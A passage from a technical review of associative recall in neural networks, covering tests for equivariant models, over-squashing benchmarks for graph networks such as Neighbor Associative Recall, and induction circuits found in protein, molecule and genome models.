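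Checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model, showed a similar pattern when translating Spanish to English. When the examples used the arbitrary labels "X" and "Y", accuracy on the first word-piece of the translation jumped at about 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second word-piece was higher and rose more gradually. With the labels "Spanish" and "English", the gap between the two disappeared.

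The study shows that pruning can be applied to a model that outputs vectors. The original method compares probabilities, so Daniels and colleagues used squared error instead. The same change would work for geometric recall. But pruning doesn't distinguish between sequence positions, so it couldn't show where a model joins a key to its value.

### How to test an equivariant model from the inside

Swapping activations could show where the join happens, as it did for tokens. The test sequences should contain each pair only once, so that the model can't use an intact copy of the corrupted pair. The keys should keep their random lengths so that the test can show whether a model uses lengths as labels.

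Two tests corrupt the task key and measure the error against the original value. The first replaces the key with a vector of the same length in a random direction. The second keeps the key's direction but changes its length. If only the change of length increases the error, the model matches keys by length.

**We can restore one stream at a time.** To do this, we would save the projection's output from the original run and put it back into the corrupted run at one position, before the long convolution or attention spreads it. We would restore only the scalars, then only the vectors, then both. We would leave the averages over the whole sequence at their corrupted values, because they also contain information about the key. We would then calculate the share of the damage repaired, as in the token experiments but with errors instead of probabilities.

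| What repairs the error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Scalars at the value's position | The model labels the value with a number derived from the key |
| Vectors at the value's position | The model stores the key's direction with the value |
| Either stream at the key's position | The model matches the query to the key there |
| Both streams together, but neither alone | The information is split between the streams |

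The projection also takes in the following token, so a model can copy the value to its key's position and join the two there. The key's position is therefore more important to examine here than in the token experiments. Corrupting the value and restoring the key's position would test whether the model does this.

To test whether the model returns the stored vector, one can rotate the vectors at the value's position and leave all other positions unchanged. If the model does return that vector, a quarter turn should change its answer from (2, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0), and rotating a different value should have no effect. Rotating the whole vector stream would not test this, because an equivariant model's answer must then rotate regardless of its mechanism.

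The vectors at that position may also contain the key's direction, in which case rotating them would break the match. In G-Transformer, a researcher can avoid this by rotating only the attention value. A Hyena layer is harder to test because it moves information between positions through q and k, while v stays where it is. The researcher would have to rotate the channels in small groups to find which ones contain the answer.

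**Account for the pooled readout.** Because both Hyena models pool all positions, the answer never has to reach the query's position. A model could instead send the query to every value and let the right value respond, as in the length-based solution above. If h(i) is the vector at position i before an average over N positions, and w is the correct answer, that position's contribution is

h(i)·w / (N·|w|²).

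The contributions add up to 1 when the output is exactly right. If most of the total comes from the value's position, the retrieval happened there. In SE(3)-Hyena, another network follows the average, so the formula describes only the input to that network. Retraining the models to answer at the last position would make the results easier to compare with the token experiments, but it might change the mechanism.

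### Tools for models with built-in symmetry

As of December 2026, no study seems to have run such a test on a rotation-equivariant model. *Latent space design of interatomic potentials* (2026) observes that models of atomic forces have become less interpretable as they have grown and adopted equivariance. However, symmetry simplifies some interventions. The vector stream's average over randomly oriented inputs is zero, because every activation is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. Zero ablation and mean ablation are therefore the same for that stream, although they can differ for the scalars.

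Ông and Bökman (2026) prove in *Inherent Trade-offs When Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-Head Self-Attention* that when the input to an exactly equivariant attention layer rotates, its heads can only exchange roles. For example, with quarter turns of an image, four heads might each handle one orientation. In a vision transformer they trained on drawings of arrows, four of the six heads in the last layer formed such a group. Rotations in three dimensions can grow gradually from zero, but a head can't gradually become another head, so each active head must be equivariant by itself. Heads with identical attention patterns are an exception, since only their combined output must be equivariant.

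Removing one head from a layer with exact three-dimensional symmetry therefore leaves the layer equivariant, so any damage comes from losing what the head computes, not from breaking the symmetry. With quarter turns, a researcher should remove the whole group of heads together. The theorem covers single layers with exact symmetry, so it doesn't apply to models that have learned the symmetry only approximately.

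Another possible tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. On data with symmetries, an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate feature for the same object in every orientation. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, train the features to stay the same when the input rotates, and learn a matrix that predicts how the activation changes.

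The tests used models of drawn shapes, galaxies and blood cells, with quarter turns and reflections. The matrix explained at least 97 percent of the variance in the turned activations for shapes, about 95 percent for galaxies and 88 to 89 percent for blood cells. For galaxies, assuming no change already explained 91 to 92 percent, so the gain was small. Classifiers trained on the new features were more accurate than those trained on ordinary sparse features, even though the new autoencoders often reconstructed the activations less well. These classifiers are probes, so their accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the features.

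Applying the method to three-dimensional rotations would take more work, and Erdogan and Lucic leave continuous symmetries to future research. Their two matrices cover symmetries that combine repeats of one transformation with repeats of another. Even the 24 rotations of a cube don't fit this form, because each returns to the start within four repeats, so two of them give at most 16 combinations. Erdogan and Lucic note that further matrices could extend the method. An equivariant model would not need the matrices for the vector stream, since each vector turns with the input.

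For recall, the larger problem is that the random version has no fixed vocabulary, so a dictionary of features couldn't include one for a pair that occurs in only one sequence. It might still have features that show that a position contains a value, or that its key was long. Swapping activations doesn't require a feature for each pair, and it directly tests whether the model uses what it has stored.

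## Rebuilding the task for graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. The nodes have no order, so a value can't follow its key as it does in a sequence. Most neural networks for graphs use message passing. In each round, every node combines its neighbours' vectors, often by adding them, and uses the result to update its own vector. Information moves one edge per round.

The combined message has the same size whether a node has two neighbours or a thousand. *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (Alon and Yahav, 2020) calls the resulting loss of information over-squashing. The number of nodes that can influence a given node often grows exponentially with the number of rounds, but that node's vector stays the same size. The paper compares this with the recurrent networks used before attention, which had to fit a whole input sequence into one vector.

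### Low sensitivity and full storage

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *GLSTM*, distinguish two problems that go by this name. One is low sensitivity, where changing a distant node's input barely changes the output. After l rounds, the derivative of node v's vector with respect to node u's input is at most

(c·w·d)ˡ · (Oˡ)ᵤᵥ,

where c is the steepest slope of the nonlinearity, w the largest weight, d the width of the vectors, and O the matrix of weights that nodes give to their neighbours. On a long chain where each node averages itself and its two neighbours, the second factor for a node ten edges away is 3⁻¹⁰ after ten rounds, or about 0.00002.

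The other problem is full storage, where a node's vector can't hold all the information that a later round will need, even though every input may still affect the output. Alon and Yahav originally described this problem, but most later work measures sensitivity instead. The survey *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) still defines over-squashing as a rapid decay of sensitivity with distance. Adding edges can reduce that decay by shortening the paths, but it doesn't enlarge any node's memory.

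### Ring-Transfer and Tree-NeighborsMatch

In Ring-Transfer, two nodes sit on opposite sides of a ring, r edges apart, and the network must carry a label from one to the other. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) uses five possible labels and reports that standard networks gradually fail as r grows. The task has no keys and only one item to remember. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (Mishayev, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that the task needs at least r rounds but that the required vector size doesn't depend on r. Ring-Transfer therefore tests whether a network can carry a signal over a long distance, not how many associations a node can store.

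Alon and Yahav's task, Tree-NeighborsMatch, is a form of associative recall. The graph is a binary tree of depth r whose edges all point towards the root. Each leaf has a letter and a different number of blue neighbours. The root also has some blue neighbours, and the network must output the letter of the leaf that has the same number of blue neighbours as the root. The number is the task key and the letter is the task value. The pairing changes from graph to graph.

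At depth 4, a graph convolutional network (GCN), which adds up each node's neighbours' vectors with fixed weights, reached only 70 percent accuracy on its training data. A graph attention network (GAT), which weights each message by its content, reached 100 percent. At depth 5, no network fit the training data perfectly. Alon and Yahav attribute GAT's one-level advantage to the last step, where the root can give one of its two branches almost no weight, so a single vector has to hold information from only half of the leaves.

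They also counted the arrangements that the vector must distinguish. A vector of 32 numbers, each 32 bits long, can't give perfect accuracy beyond depth 7. By this count, the vector needs only about 19 numbers at depth 7, but even trained networks with 512 couldn't get past that depth.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of pairs and adds a round of message passing. *Shortest Path Networks for Graph Property Prediction* (2022) studies how well information travels, so it criticizes the growing number of pairs, while Blayney and colleagues study storage and object to the growing depth. They found that the sensitivity of a GCN fell much faster on these trees than on one-level trees with the same number of leaves. A falling score on Tree-NeighborsMatch can therefore come from either the number of pairs or the depth.

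### Neighbor Associative Recall

Blayney and colleagues designed Neighbor Associative Recall (NAR) to test storage without long distances. Each graph has N + 3 nodes:

- N neighbour nodes, each with a key and a value;
- a central node, connected to all of them, which must give the answer;
- an intermediate node, connected to the central node;
- a query node, connected only to the intermediate node.

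Each of the N possible keys appears exactly once. The values come from a set of N and may repeat. A neighbour's input is its key embedding followed by its value embedding. The query node has a key and zeros in place of a value, and the central and intermediate nodes start with only zeros.

With N = 3, let the neighbours hold A and 2, C and 3, and F and 9, and let the query be C:

| Node | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
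|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | (A, 2), (C, 3), (F, 9) | Their own pairs | No longer needed |
| Central | Empty | All three pairs | The answer, 3 |
| Intermediate | Empty | C | No longer needed |
| Query | C | C | No longer needed |

The query is two edges from the central node, so it arrives only in round 2. The three pairs arrive in round 1, and the central node has to keep them all because the query could match any of them. The values can be assigned in 27 ways, so the node's state must distinguish 27 cases.

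Adding up the inputs preserves the list of values but loses which key each value belongs to. The sum contains A + C + F in its key half and 2 + 3 + 9 in its value half, and the pairs (A, 3), (C, 9) and (F, 2) would give the same sum. A model could use such a sum to give the most common value, which would be right 63 percent of the time with three neighbours and 32 percent with eight. To do better, the network has to combine each key with its value nonlinearly before the pairs mix.

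A plain GCN adds its neighbours' messages before applying its nonlinearity, so its first round loses the pairing in this way. The pairing can still reach the centre in round 2, because in ordinary message passing the neighbours send messages again. But the GCN adds those messages too, with weights that don't depend on the query, so one vector must still hold every pair.

The task forces this only because the network has two rounds. If the edges carry messages both ways, the centre of a four-round network could send the query back to the neighbours in round 3, and the neighbour with the matching key could reply with its value in round 4. The centre would then have to store only the query. Blayney and colleagues tried GCNs of other depths at width 128, and two layers worked best, so training apparently didn't find this solution.

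### A matrix memory at each node

gLSTM, the network that Blayney and colleagues propose, gives every node a matrix as well as a vector. The design comes from xLSTM, a recurrent language model. Leaving out the learned gates, the central node's matrix after the first round is

S = Σ v(n)·k(n)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the neighbours, and k(n) and v(n) are an attention key and an attention value computed from neighbour n. This is the outer-product memory of linear attention, with neighbours in place of earlier tokens. Exchanging the values of two neighbours changes the matrix, so it keeps the pairing that a plain sum loses.

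gLSTM also changes who sends when. In round l, each node reads only from nodes exactly l edges away, a scheme called K-hop aggregation. The centre therefore receives the pairs in round 1 and the query alone in round 2.

| Model | Values as symbols | Values as vectors |
|---|---|---|
| gLSTM | Perfect until N equals the memory dimension, then a gradual decline | Error starts to rise quickly when N reaches the memory dimension |
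| GCN | The largest model starts to fail at N = 8 | Not solved at any N tested |

In the vector version, each value is a list of 16 random numbers and the score is the squared error. Always outputting zero gives an average error of 1 per number, and outputting the mean of the values gives slightly less, as on the geometric task.

The gLSTM result is good evidence of a storage limit, because the threshold moved with the memory dimension, as it should for an outer-product memory. The GCN result is harder to interpret. With eight neighbours, the values contain 24 bits of information, less than a single 32-bit number, so the GCN's vector was hardly full. More likely, the network couldn't learn to pack the pairs into the vector and read them out again.

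Blayney and colleagues chose model sizes that gave the GCN more parameters. However, they compared gLSTM with K-hop aggregation to a GCN without it, because K-hop aggregation helped gLSTM and hurt the GCN. gLSTM did better both with and without K-hop aggregation, but its lead was larger with it, so its matrix memory accounts for only part of the gap.

### Sensitivity when storage runs out

To check that the two forms of over-squashing can occur separately, the same team measured how strongly the central node's output depends on each neighbour's input. Overall sensitivity didn't track accuracy. Above 16 neighbours, sensitivity in the GCNs rose back to its initial level, but accuracy did not improve. In gLSTM, sensitivity tended to keep rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

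The ratio of the output's sensitivity to the neighbour that matches the query to its sensitivity to the others did track accuracy. In the GCNs, this ratio fell to 1 where recall began to fail, so the output depended on all neighbours about equally. In gLSTM, it levelled off at the memory dimension and then slowly declined. A second derivative, which measures how much the query changes the output's dependence on a neighbour's value, showed a similar pattern.

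The overall measurement supports the claim that low sensitivity did not cause the failures. The ratio is less informative, because a model that returns the right value must depend on the right neighbour, whatever its mechanism.

### Storage and retrieval without association

Each neighbour's key and value are already joined, as in the experiments of Dennis and colleagues, so NAR measures storage and retrieval but not the association step.

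A small change would bring that step back: each neighbour could hold only its key, with the value on a separate node behind it. Each key would then be joined with its value in round 1, the pairs would reach the centre in round 2, and the query would arrive in round 3 from a node three edges away.

The study also compares how much each architecture can recall, but doesn't look for a circuit. In gLSTM, the obvious place to start looking for one would be the centre's matrix after round 1. Removing one pair's outer product from this matrix should make the model fail the query for that pair and leave its other answers nearly unchanged. Swapping two neighbours' values would be the rebinding control.

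### Later recall tasks on graphs

The Two-Radius problem of Mishayev and colleagues asks for every value at once. It has n source nodes, each with an identifier and a label, and n target nodes, each with one of the same identifiers. All of them connect to a single central node, and every target must output the label of its source. All n answers have to pass through the centre, so extra rounds offer no escape of the kind that exists for NAR. The sizes of the centre's vector in all rounds must add up to at least

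(n/2b) · log₂(n/2)

numbers of b bits each.

The GCN and two other standard networks got worse as n grew from 10 to 200, although the GCN's gradients shrank only slightly. A GAT with wide vectors could still reach 90 percent at n = 200, but it was hard to train. A Set Transformer, which ignores the edges and lets every node attend directly to every other, scored 100 percent throughout. Adding more central nodes didn't help the GCN, because these nodes all receive the same messages and stay identical.

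Here too, the bound explains little of the failure. For 200 sources at 32-bit precision, it requires only 21 numbers, while the tested networks had 256 or 1,024. Mishayev and colleagues suspect the main difficulty is mapping a large set of inputs to one vector without distorting it. In *Mitigating Over-squashing without Rewiring* (2026), a network that attaches learned linear maps to the edges also scored 100 percent when built on a Set Transformer, but its score began to fall at 50 nodes when it was built on a message-passing network.

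Marcoccia (2026), in *Escaping Oversquashing*, used Two-Radius to separate writing from reading. The network has an extra memory of 192 numbers, divided into rows. In the full version, a source's identifier determines which row it writes to, and a target's identifier determines which row it reads. These are the accuracies after 5,000 training updates, averaged over three seeds:

| Memory | Parameters | Accuracy |
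|---|---|---|
| All rows receive the same summary | 3,850 | 58.6% |
| Sources write to chosen rows, a general network reads the whole memory | 32,200 | 94.3% |
| Sources write to chosen rows, targets read chosen rows | 3,850 | 100% |

With memory size fixed, most of the difference in results came from how the memory was organised. But the comparison is between separately trained designs, so it doesn't identify what any component does within a single trained network.

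Marcoccia also revisited Tree-NeighborsMatch and added a shared memory that every node can reach directly. This removes the long path and leaves mainly the problem of storing and retrieving the pairs.

| Network | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing only | 16.9% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| With one pooled vector | 73.9% | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| With separate memory rows | 100% | 100% | 26.2% |
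| With an outer-product memory | 100% | 100% | 20.9% |

A short path alone was not enough to solve the task at depth 5, where there are 32 pairs. The outer-product memory, which has the same basic form as gLSTM's, solved the task at that depth but failed at 64 pairs.

In NAR, the same N keys occur in every graph, so a network can learn a permanent place for each. Marcoccia's semantic routing task prevents this by drawing new keys for every graph. Each of eight sources holds a key vector and a value, and each of eight targets receives a slightly altered copy of one key. A network with a memory of 192 numbers arranged in separate rows answered 96.4 percent correctly. A network with a single pooled vector of the same size answered 30.7 percent correctly with a similar number of parameters and 93.9 percent with 28 times as many.

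### From synthetic graphs to molecules

gLSTM scored 0.725 in average precision on Peptides-func, a benchmark for predicting the functions of small protein fragments, compared with 0.686 for a GCN. Without K-hop aggregation, gLSTM fell to 0.603, so the matrix memory alone didn't produce the gain. The GCN did better on a companion benchmark about the fragments' structure. In Marcoccia's tests, separate memory rows made little difference to the average score on Peptides-func.

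Researchers disagree about how much over-squashing matters in practice. Alon and Yahav connected every pair of nodes in the last layer of existing networks, which cut the error in predicting properties of small molecules by 42 percent on average. Doubling the width of the vectors cut it by only 5.5 percent, which suggests that limited vector capacity was not the main problem. *Position* (2026) reports that mitigating over-squashing did not consistently improve accuracy, and questions whether the problem matters in applications.

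## Retrieval circuits in models of proteins and molecules

Chemists and biologists often write molecules as strings, which language models can read like text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each of the 20 standard kinds has its own letter. Protein language models usually train by predicting letters that the researcher has masked. Many proteins contain nearly the same segment twice, which provides a natural form of associative recall:

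RLRHQLSFYG\_PFALG … KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG

The underscore marks the masked letter. The correct answer is V, the letter at the matching place in the second segment. The letters around the gap serve as the task key and the V as the task value. In the running example, the model matches the query symbol C. Here the gap contains no symbol, so the model has to match the neighbouring letters on both sides.

### Behavioural evidence of look-up

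Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, noticed that many of the proteins that the transformer ESM2 predicted with the least uncertainty contained repeats. When they added a copy of each of 1,000 protein segments to its end, the model's uncertainty almost vanished. The same happened with random sequences, which the model cannot have memorised.

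They then also masked the matching letter in the second copy, and the model became uncertain again. Masking a different letter in that copy did not have this effect. When they replaced the matching letter with a different amino acid, the model usually predicted the replacement, even if it was implausible in that protein. This replacement test works much like the rebinding control.

Other architectures did less well. The predictions of CARP, a convolutional model, became certain only when the repeated segment was shorter than about 70 letters. Those of a Mamba-based model never became fully certain, even with segments of five to nine letters repeated 32 times. These models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show that the architecture caused the difference.

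### The circuit and its faithfulness

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, looked for the circuit behind this behaviour in two protein transformers, ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million). They used three tasks:

| Task | Sequences | ESM-3 accuracy | ESM-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic repeats | 200 random letters, including two identical segments of 10 to 30 letters | 99.8% | 99.9% |
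| Identical repeats | Natural proteins with two identical segments | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Approximate repeats | Natural proteins whose two segments differ at up to half of their positions | 79.0% | 79.7% |

In the approximate task, the segments have the same letter at the masked position but different letters next to it, such as P and A in the example above.

Each circuit search compared 500 sequences with counterfactual versions. A counterfactual replaces every letter in the unmasked segment with its closest substitute in BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily amino acids replace one another in evolution. For example, KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG becomes RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA. Replacing letters this way made predictions much worse than corrupting a control segment equally far away on the other side. The effect was smaller in natural proteins than in random sequences, which suggests that the surrounding protein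 also helps to predict the letter and that some of the accuracy on natural proteins may not come from retrieval.

Pomerants and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each attention head and feed-forward network contributes to the right answer. They kept the highest-ranked components and gave all the others their activations from the counterfactual. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance survives:

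F = (L(circuit) − L(none)) / (L(full) − L(none)).

L is the average log probability of the correct amino acid. L(full) comes from the intact model, L(none) from the model with every component replaced, and L(circuit) from the model with only the circuit intact.

Suppose the three values are −0.05 for the full model, −3.05 for none and −0.5 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then 2.55/3, or 85 percent, the threshold the team used. These log probabilities correspond to typical probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.61, so a circuit that passes the threshold can still assign much lower probabilities than the full model.

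In ESM-3, circuits containing about 14 percent of the components reached 85 percent faithfulness on synthetic and identical repeats, and circuits containing about 17 percent did so on approximate repeats. The circuit for approximate repeats worked on the other two tasks at least as well as their own circuits did, but those circuits did not work as well on approximate repeats. This suggests that the tasks share a core mechanism and that approximate repeats require additional components.

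The 17 percent figure understates the circuit's size because each feed-forward network counts as one component. On average, the circuit contained 158 of the 1,152 attention heads but 46 of the 48 feed-forward networks. However, keeping only about 3 percent of the neurons in each of those networks preserved most of the circuit's faithfulness.

The circuits also describe only successful retrieval, because the team excluded proteins on which the model did poorly and those where the counterfactual did not change its prediction. The counterfactual also corrupts the task key and the task value together. The token experiments corrupted only the key, which made it possible to locate the association step.

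### Three stages of retrieval

Pomerants and colleagues repeated the search five times on different samples and kept the 149 heads that appeared in at least four of the resulting circuits. They grouped the heads by their attention patterns and outputs. Ninety-nine attend to positions a fixed distance away, 43 favour particular amino acids, and seven are induction heads. The average induction score was 0.65 for the induction heads and below 0.05 for the other two groups.

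They describe a likely sequence of steps:

1. In early layers, position heads collect information from neighbouring letters, both before and after each position. They do for several neighbours what a previous-token head does for one. Neurons that respond to groups of similar amino acids are most important at this stage.
2. In the middle layers, induction heads attend from the gap to the matching position and copy its letter. They are the first components to raise the probability of the right answer. Some neurons that respond to repeated segments lower it.
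3. In the last layers, feed-forward networks adjust the probabilities of the possible answers, with a smaller contribution from the heads that favour particular amino acids.

In a protein model, an induction head reads from the matching position itself, not the one after it, because the key consists of the amino acids around that position.

The evidence is stronger for the last two stages than for the first. On the researchers' measure of direct influence on the output, feed-forward networks scored 65.5 and induction heads 40.9, but position heads only 2.6. Position heads would be expected to score low if they work through later components, but the low score doesn't establish that they do. Removing the position heads and checking whether the induction heads still find the matching letter would test this link. The faithfulness test can't show where the model stores the neighbours' information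 either, because it replaces the output of whole components.

The parts specific to biology are mostly neurons. The team identified 3,394 important neurons in ESM-3 and matched each to the property that best predicted its activity. Single amino acids were the most common match, followed by groups of amino acids that are interchangeable under BLOSUM62. One neuron, for example, responds to both isoleucine (I) and valine (V), which often replace each other in evolution.

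Because BLOSUM62 also supplied the counterfactuals, it might have favoured such neurons. To check this, the researchers shuffled the letters of the segment instead. They found 83 percent of the neurons again, and 73.5 percent of those matched to biological groups, so the choice of counterfactual explains at most a small part of the result.

### The two protein models compared

ESM-C has fewer attention heads than ESM-3, but more of them are induction heads:

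| | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Components needed for approximate repeats | About 17% | About 25% |
| Attention heads kept | 149 of 1,152 | 102 of 648 |
| Position heads | 99 | 62 |
| Heads that favour certain amino acids | 43 | 28 |
| Induction heads | 7 | 12 |
| Neurons needed in each feed-forward network | About 3% | About 7% |

The order of events is similar in ESM-3 and ESM-C. But the last feed-forward network in ESM-3 lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, while the final ones in ESM-C raise it.

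ESM-3 also has neurons that respond to proline and glycine, amino acids that disrupt the spiral segments known as alpha helices. The team found none in ESM-C. ESM-3 was trained on protein structure and function as well as sequence, which may explain the difference, though the models also differ in other ways.

### Matching by similarity and alignment

Unlike the token task, approximate repeats require a graded comparison of keys. A simple way to describe it is to give every candidate position j a score for how well its surroundings fit those of the gap at position i:

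score(i, j) = Σ M(x(i+d), x(j+d)).

Here x is the sequence, and the sum runs over the distances d that the position heads cover. For exact matching, M is 1 for identical letters and 0 otherwise. In the protein at the start, 13 of the 15 neighbours match, so V's position scores 13. If M measured similarity instead, it would also give some credit for the first letters, R and K, which readily replace each other. Neurons that respond alike to similar amino acids could produce this effect, but no one has measured M inside ESM-3.

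*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) supports the first half of this idea by proving that a two-layer induction circuit can weigh partial matches of the context, without needing an exact match. Proteins add the second half, in which different symbols may count as partly the same.

Accuracy on approximate repeats depends heavily on how much evidence the segment provides. These are the results for ESM-3:

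| Share of letters that differ | 1–10 letters | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 77% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| 25 to 50% | 45% | 63% | 85% | 92% | 96% |

Pomerants and colleagues also took identical repeats and changed more and more letters in one copy, leaving the answer unchanged. The estimated contribution of the induction heads dropped sharply after 30 to 40 percent of the letters had changed in segments of 10 letters, about 70 percent in segments of 20, and 75 to 80 percent in segments of 30. Roughly six or seven original letters remained in each case, so the number of matching letters seems to matter more than their percentage, although three lengths are too few to establish a rule.

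The matching letters don't have to be adjacent. Kantroo and colleagues made pairs of random sequences that agreed only at every second position, and ESM2 still gave a high probability to the letter at the matching position. They suggest the model has learned something like sequence alignment, the standard method for finding which positions in two sequences correspond.

Accuracy fell to 42.9 percent in ESM-3 and 48.1 percent in ESM-C when the masked letter was next to an insertion or deletion. In the segments GNAASATKLQTSR and GNAASAT\_ATQDSR, for example, the masked letter is K. The seven letters before the gap match, but the second segment has an extra letter after it, so the Q is three places after the gap but only two places after the K in the first segment. A head that compares neighbours at fixed distances would miss this match, which may explain the errors. The researchers left these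 cases out of the circuit analysis because accuracy was so low.

Kantroo and colleagues had found that a copy with many mutations, including insertions and deletions, still reduced the model's uncertainty. This is compatible with the later result because they averaged uncertainty over the whole segment, while the later test used only letters next to an insertion or deletion.

Matching works differently in RNA, where a strand can fold back on itself if one stretch is the reversed complement of another, with A pairing with U and C with G. For example, CGGAU pairs with AUCCG. Kantroo and colleagues found that the larger of two RNA models became almost certain about a random sequence when they appended its reversed complement. Appending a copy that was only reversed or only complemented helped neither model. The larger model had therefore learned this pairing, which is common in real RNA, without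 learning reversal and complementation separately.

### Ring closures in molecule strings

SMILES is a notation for small molecules that uses digits to mark rings. In C1CCCCC1, which stands for cyclohexane, the two 1s show that the first and last carbons are bonded. A model that writes such strings has to close every ring it opens, possibly many symbols later. It also has to close the parentheses that enclose side branches.

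In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) studied a transformer with six layers of eight heads, trained on SMILES strings of drug-like molecules. They measured "pointer mass", the average attention weight from a closing symbol to its opening partner. They also ablated heads and measured how much the score of the correct symbol fell relative to control symbols, and how many of 10,000 generated strings were valid molecules.

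| Head (layers and heads numbered from 0) | Pointer mass | Loss in the correct symbol's score | Valid molecules after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, head 7 (rings) | 30.7% | 0.51 | 79.6% |
| Layer 1, head 2 (rings) | 3.3% | 4.98 | 25.4% |
| Layer 2, head 3 (branches) | 49.0% | 0.58 | 63.7% |
| Average of ten random heads | – | – | 90.3% |

Almost all the molecules the intact model produced were valid. The head that attends most to the opening digit is therefore different from the one that ring closure depends on most. Varadi and colleagues call the first head a pointer and the second a writer. The writer is in the earlier layer, so it cannot use the pointer's output from the same step. The team concludes that the two heads have separate roles but acknowledges that other pathways may contribute.

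They measure pointer mass at the closing digit, after the model has already written it, which may explain part of this. The pointer may therefore record that a ring has closed, while other components determine the digit one step earlier. In the running example, the pointer's behaviour would correspond to attending from the final C to the earlier C instead of to the 3.

Ring closure resembles recall because the relevant symbol can be at any distance and the model has to match it by content. It differs in three ways:

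- No query tells the model to close a ring. The model has to decide when to do so.
- The model doesn't have to fetch a separate value. A record of the digits still open would be enough, and if only one ring is open, only one digit can close it.
- There may be several valid answers. C1CCC2CCCCC can continue with 2C1 or 1C2, and the two strings describe different molecules.

A version of the rebinding control would help to show whether a model looks up the digit that opened a ring or has merely learned to write 1. The researcher could start a ring with an unusual digit, as in C7CCCCC, and check whether the model closes it with a 7. Changing the digit does not change the molecule that the SMILES string represents.

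The same transformer also tracks how many more bonds each atom can form. A probe read this number from layer 3 with 99.08 percent accuracy. Adding the corresponding direction to the activations made double and triple bonds slightly more likely but rarely changed the model's choice. The model has to compute this running tally from several earlier symbols, which is a different problem from retrieving a stored item.

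### Genome models

The closest published test on a genome model is behavioural. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, which predicts the next letter of DNA and combines convolutional layers with attention. They encoded eight-bit strings as DNA letters, showed the model examples of a hidden rule, such as reversing the string, and had it apply the rule to a new string. With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo2 scored more than 40 percent on average over 100 rules, well above the score for repeating the most common output.

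Each rule had only eight trials. When the rule was to copy the input, the largest Evo2 got five right (62.5 percent) and the language model Qwen3-14B got one (12.5 percent). The test string never appeared among the examples, so the model could not look up the answer there. The experiment is good evidence that Evo2 can infer rules from its input, but it doesn't test associative recall. Breslow and colleagues leave the search for circuits to future work.

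Evo2 does worse with pairs of sites that affect how the genome folds. Many chromosome loops form between two distant CTCF protein binding sites that face each other. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (Lee, 2026) tested Evo2 on stretches of one million DNA letters. The model did not distinguish changes at functional sites from matched random changes, and it failed to generate the paired sites reliably. Lee concludes that Evo2 has learned the local pattern of the sites but not their larger organisation.

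A recall test on DNA would need to control for base composition. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) found a correlation of 0.961 between the likelihood the smallest Evo2 model gave a sequence and the sequence's share of A and T. Adding a repeat could therefore change the likelihood through its composition alone, so researchers should compare the effect with that of adding a shuffled copy, which has the same letters in a different order. *Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models* relates attention scores to known biological features, which can suggest attention heads to test by intervention.

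### Structure predictors

The models described so far in this section take strings as input. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its SMILES string or amino-acid sequence, so these models have no input vectors that rotate with the molecule and no output vector that should rotate with them. Their circuits are evidence of retrieval in structured data, but they don't show how an equivariant model could retrieve a vector.

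However, much of what a transformer's later layers compute can depend on the order in which a string lists a molecule's atoms. Varadi and colleagues wrote the same molecules in a different order and compared the features that sparse autoencoders found in their transformer. With the largest autoencoders, the overlap between the two sets of active features fell from 0.99 in the first layer to 0.22 in the last.

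Structure predictors such as ESMFold come closer to three dimensions because they take a protein's sequence and output the coordinates of its atoms. In between, a stack of layers called the folding trunk updates one set of features for each amino acid and another for each pair. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), which trained sparse autoencoders on both sets in ESMFold, points out that the sequence model has no pair features.

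Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, swapped activations in the trunks of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. They took activations from a protein region that forms a hairpin, two strands lying side by side, and inserted them where another protein has a helix. In ESMFold, swapping both the per-residue and pairwise features throughout the trunk produced the donor region's shape in about 40 percent of roughly 10,000 cases, which included swaps from helix to hairpin.

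The researchers then used the successful cases to test which layers matter. In ESMFold and OpenFold, swapping the features of single amino acids worked best in early layers, and swapping the pair features worked later. The order was the same in Boltz-1, but swapping pair features worked through most of the trunk. In ESMFold, blocking the path from single to pair features in the early layers almost eliminated the new hairpins, while blocking it after layer 12 had no effect.

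The early stage resembles an association step because it combines information about two distant amino acids in one place. But the architecture provides a place for every pair from the start, and no query retrieves a stored value. The model also uses what it learned in training to pair amino acids, whereas in a recall task the input determines the pairs.

These experiments don't test equivariant retrieval either. The trunk's features are scalars, and a separate structure module turns them into coordinates. Lu and colleagues found that swapping activations in that module was much less effective. A recall test with vectors would have to use coordinates as input and check whether the retrieved vector rotates with them.
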